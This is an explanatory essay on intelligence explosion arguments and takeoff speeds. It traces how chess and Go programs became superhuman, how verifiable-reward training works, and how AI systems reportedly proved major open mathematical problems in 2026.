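# Intelligence explosion dynamics: from winning at chess to curing cancer to achievements beyond human reach

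## The three-step picture and what it assumes

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. The process would lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1950s and still disagree about whether it would happen, how long it would take and what could slow it down.

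Popular accounts often suggest that an AI system will quickly progress through three steps. It masters a game such as chess, soon afterwards solves a great scientific problem such as curing cancer, and then does things that no human could foresee or perhaps even understand. This sequence combines pieces from different writers, several of whom left out the game or the cancer cure. The time they allow for the AI's progress ranges from under three hours to about a year or more.

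### Training, running, compute and agents

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. The network attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text or choosing a move in a game. A training program scores the attempt, adjusts the numbers so that similar attempts will score slightly better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers call the result a model. Running the model means using the numbers set in training to compute an output from an input.

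Compute is the hardware, and the calculations done on it, that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Training a model takes much more compute than running a single copy of it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, puts the figure at 100 to 1,000 times as much, although any such figure depends on how long the copy runs. A company that has just finished training a model therefore already has the hardware to run many copies of it at once.

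An AI agent is a model that works through a task using tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. It takes an action, then uses the result to choose the next one. Hastings-Woodhouse counts the ability to carry out long, multi-step tasks among the requirements for automating AI research.

### From Good's argument to the popular story

The British mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion and gave the idea its classic form. In 1951, Alan Turing had already thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to the timeline of early arguments in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good described the mechanism in 1959, again in talks in 1962 and 1963, and then in the paper that made it famous, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

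flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post on the paper, reproduces Good's short argument in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often drop.

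Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. That dates the start of the explosion, but the famous passage contains no figure for its speed. It also doesn't mention games or medicine. Good did anticipate the third step of the popular picture, achievements beyond human reach. He expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), and he asked about the machines that other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

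*The Mind of the Machine*, an essay published in Playboy in 1968, treated it as certain that the world chess champion would one day be a computer, although the computers then playing each other in California and Moscow played badly. It also predicted that once machines passed the border of real intelligence, they would improve themselves in a chain reaction, and a "mental explosion" would follow within a very few computer generations. At perhaps a few months per generation, that implies something like a year.

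Later versions of this picture described faster progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, answering a magazine's question about what would change everything, described a "seed AI" that designs a smarter version of itself, which then does the same, with each cycle quicker than the last. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, gave "weeks, hours" as the time for the whole process. He then listed technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly, including medical nanotechnology, uploading human minds to computers, and self-replicating space probes.

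Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), a two-part essay on the blog *Wait But Why*, has the most extreme timing. Kottke (2015) reproduced its best-known passage in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. After decades of work, a computer reaches the understanding of a four-year-old child. Within an hour it produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, which physicists have sought for generations. Ninety minutes later it is a superintelligence, 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban presented this only as a possibility. In his version a theory of physics replaces the cancer cure, which makes the speed easier to believe because a theory can be written down without a laboratory.

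Urban also illustrated the third step with a staircase on which each stair is a level of intelligence, in a passage quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016). A chimpanzee can never understand that someone can build a skyscraper. By the same logic, a machine only two stairs above humans would do things that people could not understand even if it tried to explain them. Near the top of the staircase, the machine would be as far above people as people are above ants.

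Hastings-Woodhouse's explainer comes closest to the full three-step sequence. It starts with machine victories at games: IBM's Deep Blue at chess in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go in 2016, and Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus at poker in 2017. She grants that these victories imply only that machines overtake people at one task after another. She argues that this could lead to an explosion because AI research is itself one of those tasks. An automated researcher could work without sleep and in thousands of copies. She cites an estimate that AI would take less than a year to go from matching humans at AI research to being vastly superhuman. The benefits she lists include cures for diseases. She compares what would come afterwards to playing against the chess champion Garry Kasparov, where anybody can predict that he will win without knowing which moves he will use.

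Many specialists also find the idea plausible. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, 53% of respondents gave an intelligence explosion at least even odds. The scenario in the question was a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years, which is milder than Urban's story.

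### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, classified takeoffs by how long they last, and *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, lists his categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Urban's story describes a fast takeoff, while the one-year upper limit in the estimate that Hastings-Woodhouse cites is moderate.

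The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defines a fast takeoff more broadly than Bostrom does. In Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a loose adaptation of Bostrom's book for lay readers, a fast takeoff lasts "days or weeks". A two-week climb falls between Bostrom's categories but counts as fast under this definition. The broader definition is more convenient, because few arguments depend on the difference between a day and two weeks.

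Alexander cares about the categories because of the time they leave for a response. To show how much depends on assumptions that are easy to miss, he invented a scale of intelligence (warning that real IQ does not work this way) with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the average human at 100 and Einstein at 200. If machines gain about two points a year, they take about fifty years to get from the average human to Einstein, and society can study and correct them along the way. But evolution needed about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and only about five million more to get to humans, which suggests to Alexander that the human range is narrow. He therefore redrew the scale with chimpanzees at 60, the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100, so that machines improving at the same pace would get from the average human to Einstein in one year.

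Alexander's precedent for such a moderate takeoff was the game of Go. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old with the help of a large handicap. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Alexander added fifty years to each date and used the result to illustrate AI progress as a whole.

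He used a calculation to illustrate a fast takeoff. Suppose an AI as able as Einstein makes one revolutionary discovery every five years. On a computer 200 times faster, it makes one about every nine days. Suppose also that it works on AI, and that each discovery makes it 10% faster. If it starts on January 1, it makes its first breakthrough around January 10, the second on January 18 and the third on January 25. By March 20 it makes one a day, and late on March 29 it makes one every second.

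The dates follow from the premises, absurd as they look. Alexander's calendar fits a series in which each wait is a tenth shorter than the last: 9 days, then 8.1, then about 7.3. The sum of such a series is finite and equals the first wait divided by the fraction by which the waits shrink, which here is 9 ÷ 0.1, or 90 days. All the breakthroughs therefore happen before about the end of March, however many there are, unless the machine first reaches a limit it cannot get around. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, such as the nine days, the constant gain of a tenth, or the absence of a nearby limit.

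### Six assumptions

*Superintelligence 6* breaks Bostrom's argument into ten steps, adds assumptions that his chapter seems to use without stating them, and asks readers which ones they believe. The popular sequence, from winning at chess to curing cancer to achievements beyond human reach, rests on somewhat different assumptions.

1. Skill carries over from games to science. This can mean two things. On the stronger reading, the same system that plays chess goes on to do biology. On the weaker one, only the method carries over, so that developers can train a new system for science in the way they trained the old one for games, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned several board games by one method. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on the weaker reading when she notes that humans developed the art of Go over many generations, while a DeepMind program became superhuman in days by playing against itself.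 In either case the skill or the method has to work where nobody supplies complete rules and a final score.

2. AI can do AI research. Good's definition settles the point in advance, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity surpasses them at this one. For real systems, which are better at some tasks than at others, it is a matter of degree. Bostrom's term for the important threshold is "crossover", the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far away that point can be with the example of Google. If the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05% of their time. Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback is real, but it is far too weak to notice.

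3. Each gain makes the next one easier enough. A better AI system speeds up the search for further improvements. At the same time researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder. Progress accelerates only if the help outweighs the added difficulty, and it has to keep doing so round after round. Bostrom expressed the balance as a ratio, with the growth of intelligence equal to the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making the system smarter, and economists' growth models make it more exact. In Alexander's example the balance is simply given: every breakthrough yields the same gain of a tenth, however many have gone before. The online forum LessWrong builds this condition into its definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires "fast, consistent returns" over an extended period.

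4. Each round is short. A round runs from one AI system to the better successor that it helps to build, and its length is the generation time. This is a separate matter from whether the rounds shrink. If Alexander's first wait were two years instead of nine days, and each later wait still came out a tenth shorter than the last, the whole series would take twenty years instead of ninety days. The published stories differ widely here. The Playboy essay allowed a few months for each generation, while Urban's machine would have to complete its rounds in minutes.

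5. Results in the physical world can come at the speed of thought. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. If so, faster thinking brings faster results nearly everywhere, including in medicine. The technology writer Kevin Kelly took the opposite view, which *Superintelligence 6* reports: faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. The question bears on the cancer cure, which has to work in living patients, and it can bear on self-improvement too. In LessWrong's sample story, the AI invents a molecular machine, has it built and deployed, and uses it to turn a stretch of bedrock into a supercomputer, all before it reaches superintelligence. Some of its rounds therefore depend on manufacturing.

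6. There is much room above human level. Alexander's loop runs until it meets a physical limit that even an entity far smarter than Einstein could not get around, and he assumes that this limit is very high. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the differences between individual humans could be microscopic beside the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Some tasks clearly have a low ceiling. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no amount of intelligence improves on that. The third step of the sequence requires that science and technology be very different from noughts and crosses, and that greater intelligence keep turning into greater achievements.

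It is possible to accept some of these assumptions and reject others, as a response to Urban shows. Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, agreed with most of the essay. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) accepted that the path from human-level AI to superintelligence would consist "mostly or entirely" of self-improvement. He also believed that a superintelligence with humane goals could bring radical benefits. So he granted that AI can do AI research and that there is much room above human level, but he objected to Urban's ninety-minute timescale. He wrote that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world and that a learner sometimes has to wait for a natural process to unfold, whereas on Urban's timescale even a one-second experiment is slow.

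## How programs became superhuman at chess and Go

Computers overtook the best humans at chess and Go by two methods. Twentieth-century chess programs searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with formulas that people had written. From 2015, DeepMind's programs learned to judge positions, at first from human games and later only from games against themselves. Using the later method, AlphaZero went from random moves to outplaying the leading chess program in four hours, which is much of the reason people picture the climb as sudden.

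### Deep Blue: search with a hand-made evaluation

In principle, a computer could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a chess player has about 35 legal moves on each turn and that a game lasts about 80 turns. That makes roughly 35 to the power of 80 lines of play, a number with 124 digits. For Go, with about 250 legal moves and 150 turns, the number has 360 digits. A practical program therefore looks only a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are.

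Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and other programs of its type estimate how good a position is by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. Programmers choose features that a strong player would notice, such as the pieces each side has left, their freedom to move, the pawn structure and the safety of the king.

The program then works backwards from the positions it has scored. At its own turns it assumes it will choose the move with the highest score, and at the opponent's turns it assumes the opponent will choose the move with the lowest. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of at least +1. It then examines another move and finds that the opponent has a reply that would leave the program at −2. It can drop that move without checking the other replies,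 because the opponent could choose that reply.

*A Self Learning Evolutionary Chess Program* (Fogel, Hays and colleagues, 2004) reports that Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second. Even at that speed, checking every sequence of three moves by each side would take about nine seconds, and each additional move by either side would multiply the time by 35, so pruning was essential. Strong chess programs also store a book of openings and tables of perfect moves for positions with only a few pieces left.

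Almost none of this chess knowledge helps with another game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, recounts that nobody found a good formula for scoring positions in Go. Programs had to learn how to score them.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero: learning to judge positions

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in three stages. First, a neural network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. It picked the human's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then improved through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. Training made moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. After a day of this on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, another network learned to predict the winner from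 a position, using 30 million positions that each came from a different self-play game.

During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It followed one line of play at a time, favouring moves that the first network rated as likely, that had turned out well so far, and that it had not yet tried often. At the end of each line, it estimated who would win and used that estimate to update the score of every move in the line. After many such simulations, it played the move it had explored most. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, it beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil.

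AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues merged the two networks into one and used search results to train it. The move chosen after a search is usually better than the one the network initially favors, so training brings the network's initial preferences closer to the search results. It also improves the network's predictions of the winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better training examples.

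AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

### AlphaZero's nine hours

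AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, to Go and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training as an attempt to make one quantity as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of a finished game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result that the network predicted, so the first term measures how wrong the prediction was. The second term compares p, the probabilities that the network gave to the possible moves, with π, the probabilities that the search produced, and is smallest when the two match. The last term penalises large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns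 in the training data.

The program played both sides of each game and ran 800 simulations for each move. It scored the final position by the rules of the game and used the updated network in later games. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
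| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Overtook an earlier champion program after | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
| Final 100-game match: won–drawn–lost | 28–72–0 against Stockfish | 90–2–8 against Elmo | 60–0–40 against AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) |

AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero's neural network made up for the difference by directing the search to more promising lines.

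Critics of the chess match objected that AlphaZero ran on a "supercomputer" and that the conditions had crippled Stockfish, as ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* recalls. DeepMind answered with a longer test, and the result held up. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program won 155 games and lost six out of 1,000, with three hours per game and extra time for each move. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. The 2018 paper gives a longer training time for Go than the earlier account did, 13 days instead of 34 hours.

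DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so only the method carried over. Even so, *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), writes that AlphaGo's victory in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for science. His company turned first to the structure of proteins, with AlphaFold.

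### What an Elo rating measures

Comparing these programs across years requires a common scale. Chess players use the Elo rating, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. A gap of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 in favour of the stronger player, so a 400-point gap means 10 to 1 and an 800-point gap means 100 to 1. These odds describe the expected split of points between the players, with a draw counted as half a win.

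| Rating gap | Odds | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A program that gains 400 Elo points every decade improves linearly in the first column, improves exponentially in the second, and slows almost to a halt in the third. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that people often describe progress in computer chess as merely linear when they could just as well call it exponential. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and neither scale is clearly more natural.

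The history of chess programs illustrates his point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a rating of about 800 for a program of 1957, roughly a human beginner's level, and 2,902 for the program Rybka in 2006, a gain of about 43 points a year. At that rate, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by about 28% a year, doubling every 2.8 years. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. The early figure is poorly sourced and the later ones come from a list for computers, so the small difference between the two rates means little. But there is no sign of a sudden acceleration after programs passed the best humans.

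A curve that bends upwards on one scale can be straight on another, so anyone who bases a claim about an intelligence explosion on the shape of a graph needs to justify the choice of scale.

### Four hours and forty-nine years

In 2006, Rybka became the first chess program with a rating above the highest human rating, Kasparov's 2,851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov nine years earlier, but a win in one short match doesn't establish a higher rating. By this measure, chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to beyond the best human. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 until 2017. AlphaZero started out worse at chess than any beginner and surpassed the best human in an afternoon.

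The four hours and the decades are both correct because they measure different things. Running a finished learning algorithm on a very large amount of hardware took four hours. People spent decades developing chess programs and the machines to run them, without having such an algorithm.

AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours, or more than 1,300 per second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many, and a single one of the 5,000 chips would have needed about five years. Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, told Scientific American that AlphaZero could learn the game's lessons automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs".

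Researchers disagree about how much of chess programs' improvement came from hardware. In 2004, Fogel and colleagues attributed five decades of steady progress mainly to faster computers and straightforward software optimisation. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* later gave more weight to ideas in software, calculating that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer of 1994. If so, better software alone could have beaten him three years before Deep Blue did, without a supercomputer. But Stockfish's developers tested it on later machines that programmers in 1994 didn't have, so the estimate doesn't show that it could have been written then.

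The speed of a takeoff depends on how long each full round of improvement takes, including the time to design the successor. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and AlphaZero came out that December. The training runs took hours or weeks, but the gaps between the programs ran from about two months to two years. The history of the research is therefore a closer comparison for takeoff than the training times, although human researchers set its pace. If AI systems took over the design work, the decades of research could shrink a great deal. Training time would then matter more, because even a system that could design its successor instantly would have to wait for it to finish training.

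AlphaZero took only hours to become superhuman at chess. That would be the right guide to how fast AI could improve AI if the task were like chess, which a fixed algorithm could practise millions of times against a clear score. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a mostly gradual takeoff, acknowledged in 2021 that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at chess, it would happen extremely fast, but he doesn't expect it to work that way.

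### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Christiano said this in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to progress in sudden leaps. AlphaGo was one of their test cases. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, calls AlphaGo a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs, which supports Yudkowsky's view, but says chess programs improved gradually, as Christiano's view would suggest.

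DeepMind's ratings make the case for a jump look strong.

| Go program | Known for | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (2015 version) | Best program before AlphaGo | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day version) | Learned without human games, 2017 | 5,185 |

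Go programs gained more than 3,200 Elo points in about two years, from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero. *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which corresponds to odds of over 5,000 to 1 of winning a game against them.

Yudkowsky emphasised that, in human ranks, Go programs had gone from about fifth-dan amateur to top professional in four years, which he considered a huge leap. He also distrusted smooth curves drawn afterwards, because someone who looks long enough will find a measure that makes any event seem predictable.

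According to Christiano, Go programs improved by about one "stone" a year from 1980 to 2015, where a stone is a fixed difference in rating. AlphaGo's first version arrived about four years after the programs of 2012 and was four or five stones stronger, so he considered it close to the trend after allowing for its extra hardware. He added that his graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so nobody had drawn it to make AlphaGo look predictable.

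DeepMind's tests confirm that hardware mattered. With eight GPUs on one machine, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890, about 960 points above the Go program Crazy Stone. With a single GPU, its rating fell to 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone. Going beyond eight GPUs helped much less. A version with 280 reached only 3,168.

The later programs are harder to fit to the trend. Christiano first estimated that they were five or six years ahead of it, then recalculated using Elo ratings. DeepMind's best program was 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put the program 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years for hardware and noted that ratings from games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate gaps at the top. His final guess was still about ten years, which he conceded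 was a lot more than five.

Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up agreeing more about the size of the jump than about what it meant. Christiano argued that few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind arrived with more engineers and compute. He said jumps happen in neglected fields like this and become rarer once a technology attracts heavy investment, as AI now does. Yudkowsky thought the first AI able to drive its own improvement might be more like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which mattered because it flew at all rather than because it improved on an existing industry's product.

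Programmers had worked intensively on chess for decades, so it is a useful test of Christiano's explanation. AlphaZero's score in the 2017 match implies a lead of about 100 Elo points over Stockfish, and its score in the 1,000-game test implies about 50. That is one or two years of progress at the usual pace in chess. Frequent draws compress the ratings of top chess programs, and Yudkowsky observed that DeepMind was aiming for generality in chess more than for raw strength. Even so, much the same method produced a leap in Go and a modest step in chess, as Christiano's explanation predicts. The explanation gives little comfort about AI as a whole if a similarly neglected route to better AI remains, and results from two board games can't show whether one does.

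### Why self-play is not recursive self-improvement

Self-play resembles the feedback loop imagined in an intelligence explosion, since each version of the network produces the games that train the next. But only the numbers inside the network change, while the learning rule, the network's layout and the search procedure stay as the engineers wrote them. Getting better at Go does not make a network better at designing networks, which recursive self-improvement would require.

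AlphaGo Zero's development shows how much a better network design can strengthen a program. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on the same set of games, replacing AlphaGo's older layout with a newer one added more than 600 Elo points. Merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. Together, the changes improved the odds of winning roughly a thousandfold. People made both changes, but a program that improved itself recursively would have to find such changes on its own.

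Strength levels off when the algorithm stays fixed. AlphaZero went from random play to the level of Stockfish, a champion program, in about 300,000 training steps. The remaining 400,000 steps added only about 100 points, judging by the final match. This comparison is rough because the match allowed much more time per move than the tests during training. To make AlphaGo Zero stronger, DeepMind doubled the depth of its network and trained it for 40 days instead of three. Ord expects other loops that improve only one component of a system to run out of gains quickly too.

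Such a plateau reflects a limit of the training method, not necessarily of the game. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit to chess performance, and the ratings of the best programs were still rising in 2020. However, people still designed the programs, and a stronger chess program did not make those people better programmers.

### What made the speed possible

Board games suit this kind of training unusually well because their rules are exact. AlphaZero could list every legal move and compute the exact position that would result. The rules also gave it a perfect simulator, so a line of play that won in simulation would also win in a real game.

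Each game ended in a win, a draw or a loss, which the program could determine for itself. Researchers call such a signal a verifiable reward. It allowed the program to learn from millions of games without a human judge.

Finally, games were easy to repeat. A lost game used a few seconds of computing and harmed no one, and the next could start at once. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours. If each game had taken an hour in the physical world, playing that many would have taken a year on 5,000 boards in use day and night.

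## From games to mathematics and science

DeepMind moved from board games to science by building a new system for each field, reusing some of AlphaGo's ideas and designing the rest from scratch. Developers also trained general language models, which write text a word or part of a word at a time, on problems whose answers a computer can check. Two of these models succeeded in mathematics without first mastering chess. In 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at a contest for school students, and in November 2026 another, working with a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

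### What carried over from AlphaGo

DeepMind looks for scientific problems that resemble Go. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes the three conditions it applies. The problem must amount to a search through an enormous number of combinations. There must be enough data to learn which combinations are plausible, or a simulator that can produce more data. There must also be a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Go meets all three conditions because it has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, its rules are a perfect simulator, and the quantity to maximise is the chance of winning.

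Protein folding is a harder case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes. A program can't find the right one by playing against itself, because it has no rule for checking whether a shape is right, as it has for checking who won a game. DeepMind relied instead on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over thirty to forty years with expensive equipment. Hassabis calls that "just about enough data".

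AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind completed in 2020, kept only AlphaGo's most general idea, that a neural network can learn which few of an enormous number of possibilities deserve attention. It used neither self-play nor AlphaGo's tree search. The engineers designed a new network that takes a protein's amino-acid sequence, along with the sequences of related proteins, and computes where the atoms lie. They trained it to bring its predictions closer to structures measured in laboratories. It then needed only seconds to predict the structure of a protein it had never encountered, and over about a year DeepMind used it to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science. That speed depended on decades of earlier laboratory work, which no algorithm had sped up. Turning a predicted structure into a medicine also takes much more work, and even a drug designed by AI has to pass trials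 in patients.

AlphaEvolve (2025) searches through computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system keeps the best versions as starting points for further changes. The computer can run every candidate, so feedback is fast and exact, as it was in Go. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

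Hassabis considers AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's training and search methods to write formal proofs. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general model, reached gold-medal standard. Hassabis describes DeepMind's scientific models as "highly specialized" and thinks that curing diseases nobody yet understands will take general systems, which can connect different subjects.

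### Training on answers that a machine can check

A general language model first learns to predict human writing, which teaches it a great deal of mathematics, but mostly by imitation. Developers then train it further with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, writing out its reasoning each time. A checker compares the final answer with the known one, runs the model's program, or tests the proof. Successful attempts score 1 and failures score 0, and training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely.

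In a common version of the method, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average score for that problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed, so the average is 0.25. Each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its weight. Over many problems, helpful habits such as checking a calculation or abandoning a hopeless approach become more common.

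If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time. Self-play provides this automatically, because the opponent is always equally strong. A language model has no such opponent, so someone has to find or generate harder problems as it improves.

A program that checks only the final answer will also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Formal proof removes this weakness. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step is valid under its rules, so a model can't earn the reward with a lucky guess.

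Verifiable rewards matter partly because older sources of training data are running short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress has relied heavily on internet data and demonstrations by human experts. On present trends, new internet data will be too scarce after 2028 to sustain progress even at today's pace, and people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, models get around both limits by learning from their own checked attempts. For Chan and colleagues, the key question is how widely this approach works in other fields. In biology, they write, advances might have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

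Slow checks can cause long delays. If a model needs a million scored attempts and each check takes one second, a developer running a thousand checks at once can score them all in about 17 minutes. If each attempt is instead a week-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would need about 19 years.

Noise in the test slows learning. If a test randomly gives the wrong result 30% of the time, correct attempts score 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.3. The gap the model learns from shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so it needs many more attempts to learn as much. More attempts don't help if the test's errors are consistent, because the model then learns those errors.

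### The proofs of 2026

Olympiad problems have known answers, but in 2026 AI systems began solving well-known open problems. In May a model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Within months, AI systems had solved much more famous ones.

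| Released in 2026 | What the proof settles | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes problem: the equations of fluid motion can break down | Internal OpenAI model |
| October 6 | Unique Games Conjecture: many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate well | Internal OpenAI model |
| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture: on most random inputs, quantum computers have no enormous advantage at yes-or-no questions | An AI system |
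| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis: a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude |
| November 23 | VP ≠ VNP: an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture | Anthropic, then OpenAI the same day |

OpenAI put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and it launched agents on all those still open. By its account, the agents reached a Navier–Stokes solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model spent 17 hours writing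 and checking the Lean version. OpenAI had begun training the internal model only on August 28, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

The 88 hours do not reliably measure what the agents could do unaided. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year, with much help from AI, and made a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts they had entered into one of the company's tools, and says he got no answer.

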